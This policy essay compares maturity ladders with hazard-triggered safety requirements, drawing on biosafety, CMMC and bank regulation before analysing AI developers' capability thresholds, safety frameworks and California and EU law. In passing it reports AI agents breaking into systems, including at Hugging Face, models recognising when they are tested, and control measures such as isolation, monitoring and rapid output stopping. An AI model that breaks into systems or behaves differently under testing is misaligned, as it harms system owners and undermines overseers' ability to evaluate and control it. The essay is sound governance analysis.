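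The last four safeguards do depend on earlier ones. Ansty can't get useful alerts about unusual behaviour until it knows what usual behaviour looks like, and buying the software sooner won't change that. Ansty therefore has to ask whether the model is too dangerous to release without these four safeguards. If it is, Ansty can keep the model to itself for longer or give it to a handful of customers whose requests an employee can read one by one. It could also store the weights with a company that already has stronger security. Some safeguards take so long that Ansty would need to start them before training the model that requires them.

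A company of 50 also has limited capacity. If Ansty can manage only three changes this month, it should probably choose the outside tests, the vetted customers and the security keys, because all three reduce the chance that someone uses this model to break into other people's systems. Under the CMM, Ansty would start with project planning and document version control, which would make it better organised but do little to reduce that danger. Limiting the number of customers also saves work, because Ansty has fewer accounts to watch.

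### Would the safeguards exist only on paper?

One objection is that a company that skips steps will get the appearance of safety without the substance. If Paulk and colleagues are right about practices without foundations, Ansty will sign a contract with the testers, receive a worrying report a week before the launch, and launch anyway because it is running out of money. That could happen, but it could also happen at an established company.

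Climbing in order doesn't prevent paper compliance either, as the bogus CMM certificates showed. A safeguard's reliance on people doing the right thing under pressure matters more than the order in which a company adopts it. Staff who can't log in without a physical key still can't during a crisis, whereas a rule that a colleague must check every code change works only as long as people obey it. A young company should therefore prefer safeguards that keep working when everyone is busy and be suspicious of any that consist mainly of a written policy.

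The decision to launch can't be automated the way a log-in can. Ansty could give an outside director the power to delay a launch, or agree in advance that the testers may publish their findings. It also needs at least one senior employee who can understand the test report and has the authority to act on it. Such a person is a real prerequisite for almost everything Ansty buys from outsiders, because a report is useless if nobody at Ansty can understand it. But Ansty can meet this requirement by hiring one person, without first reaching a higher maturity level.

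An assessor can often find out whether a safeguard works by trying it. They can attempt to log in without a key, send the model requests that the filter should block, or ask an engineer to copy the weights without permission. The launch decision is harder to test, because a company that has never launched anything has no record to examine. The assessor could give the managers an invented bad test result and watch what they do, but managers can postpone a launch much more easily in a drill than when the company needs the launch to pay its staff.

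## Threshold-triggered requirements and their record outside AI

Ansty needed outside tests because its model could break into other people's systems, and it would have needed them at any maturity level. A threshold-triggered requirement applies this reasoning by imposing a duty when a measured quantity crosses a stated value. The United States already has such requirements for laboratories, military contractors and banks. The banking rules have the best-documented results, which are not very encouraging.

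### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger needs a quantity to measure, a threshold, a duty that applies once the threshold is crossed, and someone to enforce that duty. For example, a town might require its riverside road to be closed whenever a gauge shows the river above four metres, with the police enforcing the closure.

Any of these parts can fail while the others work. The gauge may stick, or the water may rise too fast for anyone to put up the barriers after it reaches four metres. The police may be busy elsewhere, and closing the road may protect drivers but not the houses beside it.

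| | Laboratory biosafety | Military contractors (CMMC) | Banks (prompt corrective action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity watched | Danger of the microbe and of the planned work | Sensitivity of the information held | Capital as a share of assets |
| Example of a value that counts | The work could spread a serious disease through the air | The company holds controlled information | Capital below 8% |
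| Duty | Use a level 3 laboratory | Meet 110 security requirements | Submit a plan to restore capital |
| Who enforces it | Safety committees, funders and regulators | Officials who award contracts | Bank regulators |

A maturity ladder bases an organisation's next step on what it has already achieved, while a trigger bases it on the hazard. Two companies at level 2 of a ladder get the same advice even if only one handles something dangerous. Under a trigger, an inexperienced organisation has the same duty as an experienced one with the same hazard, though it may have more work to do to meet that duty.

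Choosing the quantity for a threshold usually means giving up either accuracy or convenience. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that the computing power used to train a model is fairly easy to measure but an imperfect guide to its danger, while the risk itself is what matters but is hard to estimate. Bank regulators faced a similar choice and used a number that banks already reported every quarter.

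### Biosafety: levels set by the hazard

Triggers and levels can work together. American laboratories that handle microbes use four biosafety levels, from ordinary benches for harmless bacteria at level 1 to sealed rooms for viruses such as Ebola at level 4. The level depends on a risk assessment of the microbe (how it spreads, how ill it makes people, whether a treatment exists) and the work (how much of the microbe is used, and whether the procedure could release droplets into the air).

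Different work on the same microbe can therefore require different biosafety levels. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US guidance allowed laboratories to run routine tests on patients' swabs at level 2 but required level 3 for growing the virus, which produces much more of it. A laboratory that studies only harmless bacteria has no reason to aim for level 4, however well its staff work.

Laboratories can also postpone their work, an advantage many other organisations lack. If the level 3 room isn't ready, the samples can stay in the freezer.

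The system still depends on staff knowing what they are handling. In June 2014, staff in a level 3 laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent anthrax samples to laboratories with less protection because they believed they had killed the bacteria. They had not followed a procedure that reliably did so. The rule for live anthrax was sound, but the staff wrongly thought it did not apply to these samples. Dozens of colleagues may have been exposed, though none fell ill.

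Biosafety levels are a good model of how to match protection to a hazard, but nobody knows how much they reduce infections. The United States has no national system that counts every laboratory-acquired infection, and a simple comparison between levels would mislead because the most dangerous microbes are in the best-protected rooms.

### CMMC: from five levels to three

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began much closer to a maturity ladder. The US Department of Defense announced it in 2019 so that it could stop relying on contractors' own assurances about their security. The first version had five levels and required both security practices and "maturity processes", which covered how thoroughly a company documented, managed and reviewed its security work.

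In November 2021 the department announced CMMC 2.0, a revised version with three levels. Crowell's *CMMC 2.0* (2021) describes it as having no separate maturity processes. A company's level now depends largely on the kind of information it handles.

| Level | What the company handles | Security requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information that is not for the public | 15 |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but needs protection | 110 |
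| 3 | Controlled unclassified information for the most sensitive programmes | The same 110, plus 24 more |

The official history is in the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the current scheme. About 750 public comments on the first version led to an internal review in March 2021. The review's goals included enforcing security standards against changing threats and "minimizing barriers to compliance". When it published the final rule, the Department said that having three levels simplified the process for small and medium-sized businesses and that the rule aligned the scheme with existing federal security requirements.

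According to JD Supra's *DoD Revamps Contractor Cybersecurity Requirements With CMMC 2.0*, the Department of Defense removed the old levels 2 and 4 because it had always regarded them as transitions to the levels above. Such levels make sense on a ladder, where they mark progress, but less sense when requirements depend on the kind of information being protected, unless some kind needs exactly that much protection.

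Removing the maturity processes served the same aims. The federal standards list security requirements, so a separate set of processes was an additional burden on contractors. These reasons concern cost, simplicity and consistency, not whether the processes prevented breaches or how well the five levels predicted them. CMMC 2.0 is therefore evidence that a ladder can be expensive to enforce, but it provides little evidence about whether higher maturity makes a company safer.

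### Who will check?

CMMC has a strong penalty, since a company without the required level can't win the contract, but it is also fairly forgiving. A company that scores at least 80% can get a conditional pass if its gaps are of a permitted kind, with 180 days to close them. The Department of Defense (2025) completed the legal framework with a rule that writes these requirements into contracts.

The weak point was the supply of assessors. The department estimated that 8,350 medium and large companies would need an outside assessment for level 2. It expected assessors to complete 135 of these in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. That totals 7,512 over four years, about 800 fewer than needed.

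In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended CMMC phase 2, which would have made outside assessments widespread. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the suspension to prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors. The requirements were due to take effect on 10 November. *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (SC Media, 2026) reports that government research had suggested they would drive many businesses out of military work.

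Contractors must still meet the security requirements, but Wakeman (2026) explains in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* that they can continue to assess themselves. The government also carries out some assessments. The quantity, the value and the duty therefore remain, but enforcement has largely returned to the self-assessment that CMMC was supposed to replace.

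SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) describes two further problems. Officials mark controlled information inconsistently, so a company may not know which level applies to it. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wants the scheme to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time, which can go out of date just as maturity ratings do. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

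### Banks: a trigger that fired late

Bank regulation is a much better test, because hundreds of banks crossed the threshold and researchers know what happened to them. A bank's capital is roughly what would remain if it sold everything it owned and paid everything it owed. Capital absorbs losses, so a bank with little of it can fail after a few bad loans.

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators often let failing banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. In 1991 Congress responded with "prompt corrective action", which requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), sets out the cut-offs in force in 2011. The table gives two of the ratios.

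| Category | Total capital, as a share of assets weighted by risk | Core capital, as a share of all assets | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, such as replacing managers |
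| Critically undercapitalised | A separate test: tangible capital of 2% of assets or less | | Closure, generally within 90 days |

A bank counts as undercapitalised if any one of its capital ratios is too low, so a bank with total capital of 9% but core capital of 3.5% is undercapitalised. Similarly, one failed area keeps a company at a low CMM level.

Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below the undercapitalised line. By the end of that period:

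| Outcome | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalised or on the regulators' list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and on neither list | 30 |

The trigger fired before 270 of the 295 failures (92%), but nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. All 270 cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of their assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without triggering the rule. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated the benefit at one to three percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

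The trigger was late because bad loans don't reduce a bank's capital until the bank records a loss, which it does only after borrowers miss payments and it accepts that it won't get the money back. At the end of 2007, unpaid and otherwise troubled loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, compared with 1.0% at healthy banks.

Regulators had seen many of these problems. Of the 252 failed banks GAO examined, 82.5% had been on a watch or review list in the two years before they failed. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But regulators didn't have to act when a bank was listed, and GAO found their responses inconsistent. The law required them to act only after a later signal.

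In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the inspectors general of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) reached much the same conclusion. Regulators had generally carried out the mandatory steps, but by the time those steps were required, they had few options left. They had also found it hard to restrain banks earlier, while the risky lending was still profitable.

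The weakness remained in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed. GAO found that both had strong capital measures the year before, and that supervisors issued no enforcement actions even though they had identified problems at the two banks as early as 2018. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) gives the estimated cost to the insurance fund as $22.5 billion.

### What the failures leave out

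Defenders of prompt corrective action can fairly say that a study of failed banks misses the policy's main benefit. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold more capital than the rules require to stay well above the threshold. A bank that survives a recession because of that extra capital never appears among the 569 banks. The mandatory steps also stopped desperate banks from gambling on high-risk loans, and the 90-day limit gave the FDIC time to find buyers.

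The crisis was also exceptionally severe. *Fixing prompt corrective action* cites studies which found that average losses at failed banks were higher than before the rule existed. A deeper recession would raise losses under any rule, so this is weak evidence about the rule's own effect, but it is evidence against the hope that the trigger would keep losses small even in a bad crisis.

One remedy is to use a signal that changes earlier. *Fixing prompt corrective action* proposes one based on a bank's troubled loans, and GAO suggests triggers that respond to poor management, heavy concentration in one kind of asset, or exposure to interest rate changes. American supervision may be moving away from triggers based on management. *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that two of the main regulators have told examiners to focus on material financial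 risks.

### Crowding at the cut-off

A threshold gives people a reason to stay just on the side that suits them. French employment law has long imposed several additional duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and France has had far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

A bank that raises more capital to avoid the trigger is safer, which is what the regulator wants. But a bank can also avoid the trigger by delaying the recording of losses. For example, a hypothetical bank might have assets of $1,000 million and capital of $85 million, or 8.5%, and learn that it will probably lose $20 million on a property loan. If it records the loss, its capital falls to $65 million out of $980 million, or 6.6%, and regulators will step in. If it waits another quarter, it still reports 8.5%. The inspectors general found that such delays could make reported capital misleading.

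Banks near the threshold are the most tempted to adjust their figures, and that is also where accuracy matters most. Regulators can respond by checking borderline cases more closely, using a second measure that is harder to adjust, and increasing duties gradually so that a small change in the number matters less. Gradual duties make a trigger look more like a ladder, except that every step is still a response to the hazard.

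### The price of an earlier alarm

Moving a trigger earlier produces more false alarms. Only 30 of the 569 undercapitalised banks were clearly healthy by September 2010, so the undercapitalisation trigger rarely flagged a sound bank. The regulators' list of problem banks gave earlier warnings but was much less selective. The inspectors general counted 679 banks that were on the list at some point between January 2006 and March 2010 but never became undercapitalised in that period. Their other figures imply that only about 30 of these banks failed.

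Some of the other 650 or so banks may have survived because of formal enforcement actions, which were in place at 96% of such banks in the inspectors general's sample. It would therefore be wrong to call them false alarms. A warning that prompts a successful response looks like a false alarm afterwards, so a regulator who judges an early trigger only by how many disasters follow it will tend to abandon triggers that work.

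Where to put the value depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Acting is worthwhile when

chance of failure × loss that action would prevent > cost of acting

GAO estimated that a typical bank had a 2.8% chance of failing within a year, and that a share of troubled loans one standard deviation higher raised this to 7.8%. The average loss from a bank that failed after triggering the rule was $246 million. If early action cost $5 million and halved that loss, saving $123 million, it would be worth the cost when the chance of failure was above 4.1%. Regulators should then act on the bank with more troubled loans but not on the typical one. If early action cost $15 million, the break-even chance would be 12.2%, and they should act on neither.

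### How early must the warning come?

A warning can always be correct and still come too late to be useful. Suppose the safeguards take time L to build and measurements are taken D apart. In the worst case, the measured quantity passes the warning value just after a measurement, so nobody notices until the next one, D later. The safeguards then take another L to build. To be sure they are ready in time, the quantity must pass the warning value at least L + D before it becomes hazardous.

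If the quantity doubles at a steady rate, this time can be converted into a value:

warning value / hazardous value = 2^(−(L + D) / doubling time)

Suppose an AI model's ability to do something dangerous doubles every six months, developers test it every three months, and the safeguards take nine months to build. The wait for a test and the time to build safeguards (L + D) can total 12 months, or two doublings, so the warning threshold should be a quarter of the hazardous level. If the hazardous level is 100, the worst case runs as follows.

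| Month | Ability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | The ability passes the warning value just after a test |
| 3 | 35 | The next test reveals this, and work on the safeguards starts |
| 12 | 100 | The safeguards are ready just as the ability becomes hazardous |

A warning at 50 would leave the developer unprotected for six months, because the ability would become hazardous in month 6 and the safeguards would not be ready until month 12.

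Testing continuously would help less than halving the building time. With continuous testing, the developer could move the warning from 25 to 35. If it kept testing every three months but halved the building time, it could move the warning to 42. Faster progress would require a much lower warning. With a doubling every four months, the warning would have to be at an eighth of the hazardous level.

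The banking figures fit this pattern. Banks report every three months, so if a troubled bank needs nine months to raise money or find a buyer, it needs a year's warning. The capital trigger gave nearly half of the failed banks about six months or less, while the watch list typically gave 21 months.

The doubling formula is less certain than the L + D condition. Many test scores have no natural unit, so "a quarter of the hazardous level" may be no more meaningful than an average of maturity levels. Progress may also come in jumps. If each new model is four times as capable as the one before, a developer can go from just below the warning level to almost the hazardous level in one step. Tests may also miss part of what a model can do. These are all reasons to set the warning level lower than the formula suggests.

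### Can the hazard wait?

The condition assumes that the hazard keeps growing while people build the safeguards. A laboratory can prevent that growth by leaving the virus in the freezer. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. It pairs each level of risk with a minimum level of control, and a developer that can't reach the required control must pause development until it can.

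If the developer really stops, it loses time and money because of a late warning, but the public isn't exposed to danger. That is a major advantage over banking, where losses continue whatever the regulator does. But one developer's pause doesn't stop its competitors, or a thief who already has a copy of the model.

A long pause is also hard to enforce. Under CMMC, the government could have made every unprepared supplier wait for its contract, but it suspended the requirement after concluding that many suppliers would leave instead. A developer facing nine months without a product might put similar pressure on its regulator. If the developer has finished more of the work beforehand, the pause will be shorter and more likely to be enforced. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of the preparation before the final training run.

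### Capacity that must already exist

Some safeguards take so long to build that no trigger could give enough warning. The next table keeps the three months between tests and the six-month doubling time, and adds rough, invented building times.

| What the developer needs | Building time | Where the warning belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A basic filter for dangerous requests | 1 month | 63% of the hazardous level |
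| Alerts when a customer behaves unusually | 3 months | 50% |
| An experienced team to test for dangerous abilities | 9 months | 25% |
| Isolated machines and the staff to run them | 21 months | 6% |
| Protection against a government's hackers | 33 months | 1.6% |

A trigger makes sense for the first few rows. In the last row, the warning would have to come when the model had less than a sixtieth of the dangerous ability. A test would probably detect nothing at that point, and almost any model might set off a test sensitive enough to detect something. The developer has to start this work without waiting for a trigger, because it expects to need the protection eventually. Climbing the whole CMM typically took about six years, so a trigger would be even less practical for that.

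The strongest argument for gradual maturation is that a developer may be unable to meet even a perfectly designed requirement if it hasn't already built the capacity to do so. Experienced staff, reliable records of where every copy of a model is, and managers who are used to acting on bad news all take time to develop, and they are useful against many different hazards. A developer that builds them steadily will have them in place when a threshold triggers a requirement.

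But the argument favours starting with whatever takes longest to build and protects against the worst plausible hazard, whatever level a ladder gives it.

Capacity can also fade when nobody uses it. No American bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007, and FDIC officials told GAO that state regulators had closed few banks since the crises of the 1980s and 1990s. When failures returned, the states lacked recent experience, so the written procedure for closing a bank mattered more. An AI developer that goes years without a serious incident will need drills for the same reason.

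A small company can rent some of this capacity, as Ansty did with its outside testers, which works well until everyone needs it at once. About five banks a quarter fell below the capital line for the first time in 2006 and 2007, but the average rose to 48 a quarter from 2008 to September 2010. AI developers tend to reach similar abilities within months of one another, so they may all want the same few testers and security specialists at the same time. A supply of testers sized for an average year would then be far too small.

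## Capability thresholds in AI company frameworks and in law

AI developers mostly choose their own thresholds, whereas regulators decide how much capital a bank must hold. Leading developers publish frameworks in which they name dangerous abilities, explain how they test for them, and describe the safeguards that a model with such an ability needs. The thresholds for help with biological weapons are among the most detailed.

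### One threshold from start to finish

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company explains how it complies with AI laws, has three tiers for how much a model can help with biological and chemical weapons. At tier 1, a model adds little to what a search engine provides. At tier 2, it can help someone with basic technical training who is trying to make a known weapon, gets stuck when a step fails, and has no expert to ask. At tier 3, it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without human help, using laboratory equipment.

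A model reaches tier 2 if it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. Because the baseline year is fixed, small gains from successive models add up. If each new model since 2021 raised the share of novices who could complete some difficult laboratory task by three percentage points, a rule that required a ten-point gain over the previous model would never apply, however capable the models became. Measured from 2021, the fourth model would add 12 points and trigger the rule. The drawback is that a model can cross the threshold even if anyone can already download an equally helpful one.

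OpenAI first runs tests quick enough to use on every model, with a warning score chosen in advance. A low score helps rule out tier 2, but a high score isn't enough to establish it, so OpenAI then considers evidence that takes longer to gather, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model and tests by outside organisations. It treats the ability found in any one round of testing as a minimum, because better tools or prompts may reveal more.

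OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* calls the equivalent level "High". A High rating in biology triggers security controls and, if OpenAI releases the model publicly, safeguards against misuse, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version.

In the last step of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the leaders. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't release the model until it has added more protection. If the risk is acceptable, staff write down why, including what could later make that judgement wrong. OpenAI therefore makes the final decision as well as choosing the scenario, the tests, the warning score and the acceptable risk.

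### Ability, risk and computing power

Tier 2 is a capability threshold. Frameworks and laws also use two other kinds.

| Kind of threshold | Example | What it measures poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can help a novice make a known pathogen | Whether anyone will use the ability, and whether the safeguards work |
| Risk | A stated yearly chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people | Rare events, because most of the inputs are guesses |
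| Computing power | More than 10^26 operations in training | What the model can actually do |

Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. A developer can work this out before training starts, but a more efficient method may later produce the same ability with far fewer operations.

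An analyst could estimate a model's likely yearly death toll, to compare it with a risk threshold, by multiplying the number of people who would attempt an attack, the extra chance of success the model gives them, and the deaths per successful attack. If the plausible ranges are 1 to 10 people, 0.1% to 1%, and 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, the estimate ranges from 1 to 1,000 deaths a year. In practice, risk figures mostly define which harms count. OpenAI, for example, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

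### How the frameworks have changed

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model with a sufficiently dangerous ability would require the next level's safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching that level.

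OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its first Preparedness Framework, which rated models from Low to Critical. The April 2025 revision kept only the High and Critical thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, introduced "Critical Capability Levels". The company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. This schedule partly addressed the problem of lead time.

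The original promise lasted through several versions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise to pause. It separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious set of safeguards it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026).

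In its place, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress toward them. Every three to six months, it also publishes Risk Reports that compare its safeguards with those it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports with little or nothing blacked out, although no Anthropic model required such a review when version 3.0 appeared.

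The roadmap resembles a programme of gradual improvement more than a trigger. One goal is to keep central records of all important development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour. Another is to try unconventional ways of reaching very high security. This work is too slow to start only once a trigger is reached, so the roadmap fills a gap in the earlier design. But a company can miss a goal and carry on, which the original promise didn't allow.

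In its latest changes, published on 18 November 2026 as *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI instead divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
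|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages, the company's code | The model's own good behaviour, filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Many kinds of users and tasks | Good behaviour, filters, investigation of misuse afterwards |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm, so it relies on isolating the model from other systems. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Once staff use the model for real work, it needs access to those systems, and its behaviour matters more. The main trigger here is a change in what the model can access, which a company can observe more easily than a dangerous ability.

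The frameworks now differ considerably.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text compared | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 and its 2026 updates | Preparedness Framework of 2025 and the November 2026 document | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 (September 2025) |
| What calls for more protection | The company's own plans, and abilities in its map for the industry | High and Critical thresholds, and each move to a new stage | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alert thresholds |
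| How it handles doubt | Has applied safeguards when a crossing was unclear | Has treated models as having crossed when it couldn't rule that out | Sets the alert below the dangerous level |
| What must precede release | An overall judgement of risk | A safety review and acceptable remaining risk | An internally approved argument that the safeguards are adequate |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them since February. So anyone who relies on a commitment in such a policy has to check whether the current version still includes it. Frequent revision isn't a fault in itself, since models change quickly too.

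### What the law requires

These frameworks now have legal backing in California and the EU. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice gives developers a recognised way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

| Duty | What triggers it |
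|---|---|
| California: publish a safety framework and follow it | More than 10^26 training operations, and yearly revenue above $500 million |
| California: publish a report on a new model | Release by a developer above 10^26 operations |
| California: tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The incident |
| EU: notify the European Commission of a powerful model | More than 10^25 training operations |
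| EU: evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | The legal category "systemic risk", which the EU presumes above 10^25 operations |
| EU code: set measurable risk tiers and write a safety framework | Signing the code as the provider of such a model |
| EU code: add protection, or hold the model back | The developer's finding that the risk is unacceptable |

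Which developers these rules cover depends on computing power. The rules mostly call for general good practice, such as testing, planning, securing models and reporting accidents. Neither California nor the EU sets a level of biological capability at which a particular safeguard becomes compulsory. California asks large developers to explain which capability thresholds they use, but lets them choose the thresholds. The EU's code is stricter, because signatories must define at least one tier that the model hasn't reached and outline the safeguards that tier would require. They still decide which risks are acceptable.

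This makes California's law better at revealing that a developer has weakened its commitments than at preventing it from doing so. A developer may make an important change to its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it breaks its own framework, it can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company in that group.

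The rules also work best for released models. OpenAI applies the risk assessments in its legal framework to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, mainly when a model might escape oversight. California requires large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally. That requirement may prove to be one of the more important ones, because the first serious break-in by OpenAI's agents happened during an internal test.

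### Can anyone tell when a model crosses?

Quick tests are better at ruling out dangerous capabilities than at confirming them. Suppose one model in ten can really help a novice make a pathogen, and a test flags 99% of those models and 60% of the harmless ones. A model that isn't flagged has only a 0.3% chance of being dangerous. A flagged model has a 15% chance, which justifies a closer look but doesn't show that the model is dangerous. As harmless models get better at biology, the test will flag nearly all of them too, so it will do little to distinguish them from dangerous ones.

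Anthropic reports that its models have reached this "zone of ambiguity". The models pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still unclear, and by the time such a study ends, the company has more powerful models.

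Trial size is part of the difficulty. If five of 50 novices complete a task without a model and ten of 50 complete it with one, the success rate doubles, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 10% to 20%. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so test results may be a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

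Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued in 2024 that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain ability, but can't show that it has no more than that, or reliably forecast what later models will do. Both were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. OpenAI accepts much of their premise when it treats a test result as a minimum, and it adds a safety margin to compensate. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone knows how large a margin would be enough.

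Both companies have so far acted when unsure whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards in May 2025 without proof that its models needed them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI tightened security and paused work that didn't meet the new standard. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

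That is a considerable success for the approach. OpenAI acted 25 days before it was sure, whereas bank regulators often waited until losses had happened. But acting on doubt is attractive only while the safeguards are manageable. If they would require a year's work from a developer, its managers will have a strong reason to ask for better proof, which the tests can't provide.

### Does the duty hold when it becomes expensive?

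Companies have kept some of the commitments tied to their thresholds. Anthropic says that its first biological threshold led it to build better filters for dangerous requests and answers, and that the burden on the company was reasonable. OpenAI's response to Astra was more burdensome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for the company's latest models meant for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

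But OpenAI says its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July was also a reason for the changes, so the pause doesn't show how the company would respond to a worrying test result alone.

Anthropic changed its most demanding requirements before they applied. It had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, hoping to specify them later and to get government help in the meantime. By February 2026 it doubted that it could meet the requirements alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The company says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

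Removing the promise to pause was more honest than keeping it on paper and weakening its meaning, but it still matters that Anthropic removed it before it was tested. Such a promise is most valuable when a developer cannot put the required safeguards in place, because a developer that can has no need to pause. Anthropic removed the promise partly because it expected to be unable to meet the requirement.

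Anthropic made a smaller change in 2025, when version 2.2 of its policy excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its next security standard had to stop. It first applied that standard eight days later. Stopping a determined employee with access to the model weights is very hard, so the narrower standard may have been the realistic one. But the change raises a similar doubt, because outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic had improved the definition or fitted it to the security it already had.

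OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI confirms that the risk has really changed and announces the adjustment. In August 2026, OpenAI began to revise the whole document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that this happened as models approached or reached thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. The changes OpenAI had already made added duties, so a rewrite near a threshold doesn't always weaken a framework.

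The companies' best defence is that stopping alone may achieve little, but the strength of that defence depends on the danger. If three developers sell models that can help with a weapon and one withdraws, an attacker can use either of the others. Stopping does more to prevent accidents in the developer's own laboratory. If each of the three has an independent 2% yearly chance of a serious escape, the chance of at least one is 5.9%, and it falls to 4.0% if one developer stops. A company that can't secure its weights also can't blame its competitors if they are stolen. Competition is therefore a better reason to keep selling a model than to keep training one in a poorly protected laboratory.

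MIRI and Anthropic agree that one company can't make the whole industry safe. MIRI concludes that governments should prepare to halt development together. Anthropic prefers to continue, publish the gaps in its own protection and press for rules that become stricter as the risk grows. The Future of Life Institute criticises the companies for lacking an adequate plan for the systems they are trying to build. In its Summer 2026 Index, no company, even those with the most detailed frameworks, got better than a D+ for existential safety. The grades are a panel's judgements rather than measurements, but Anthropic's account of its undefined higher levels gives them some support.

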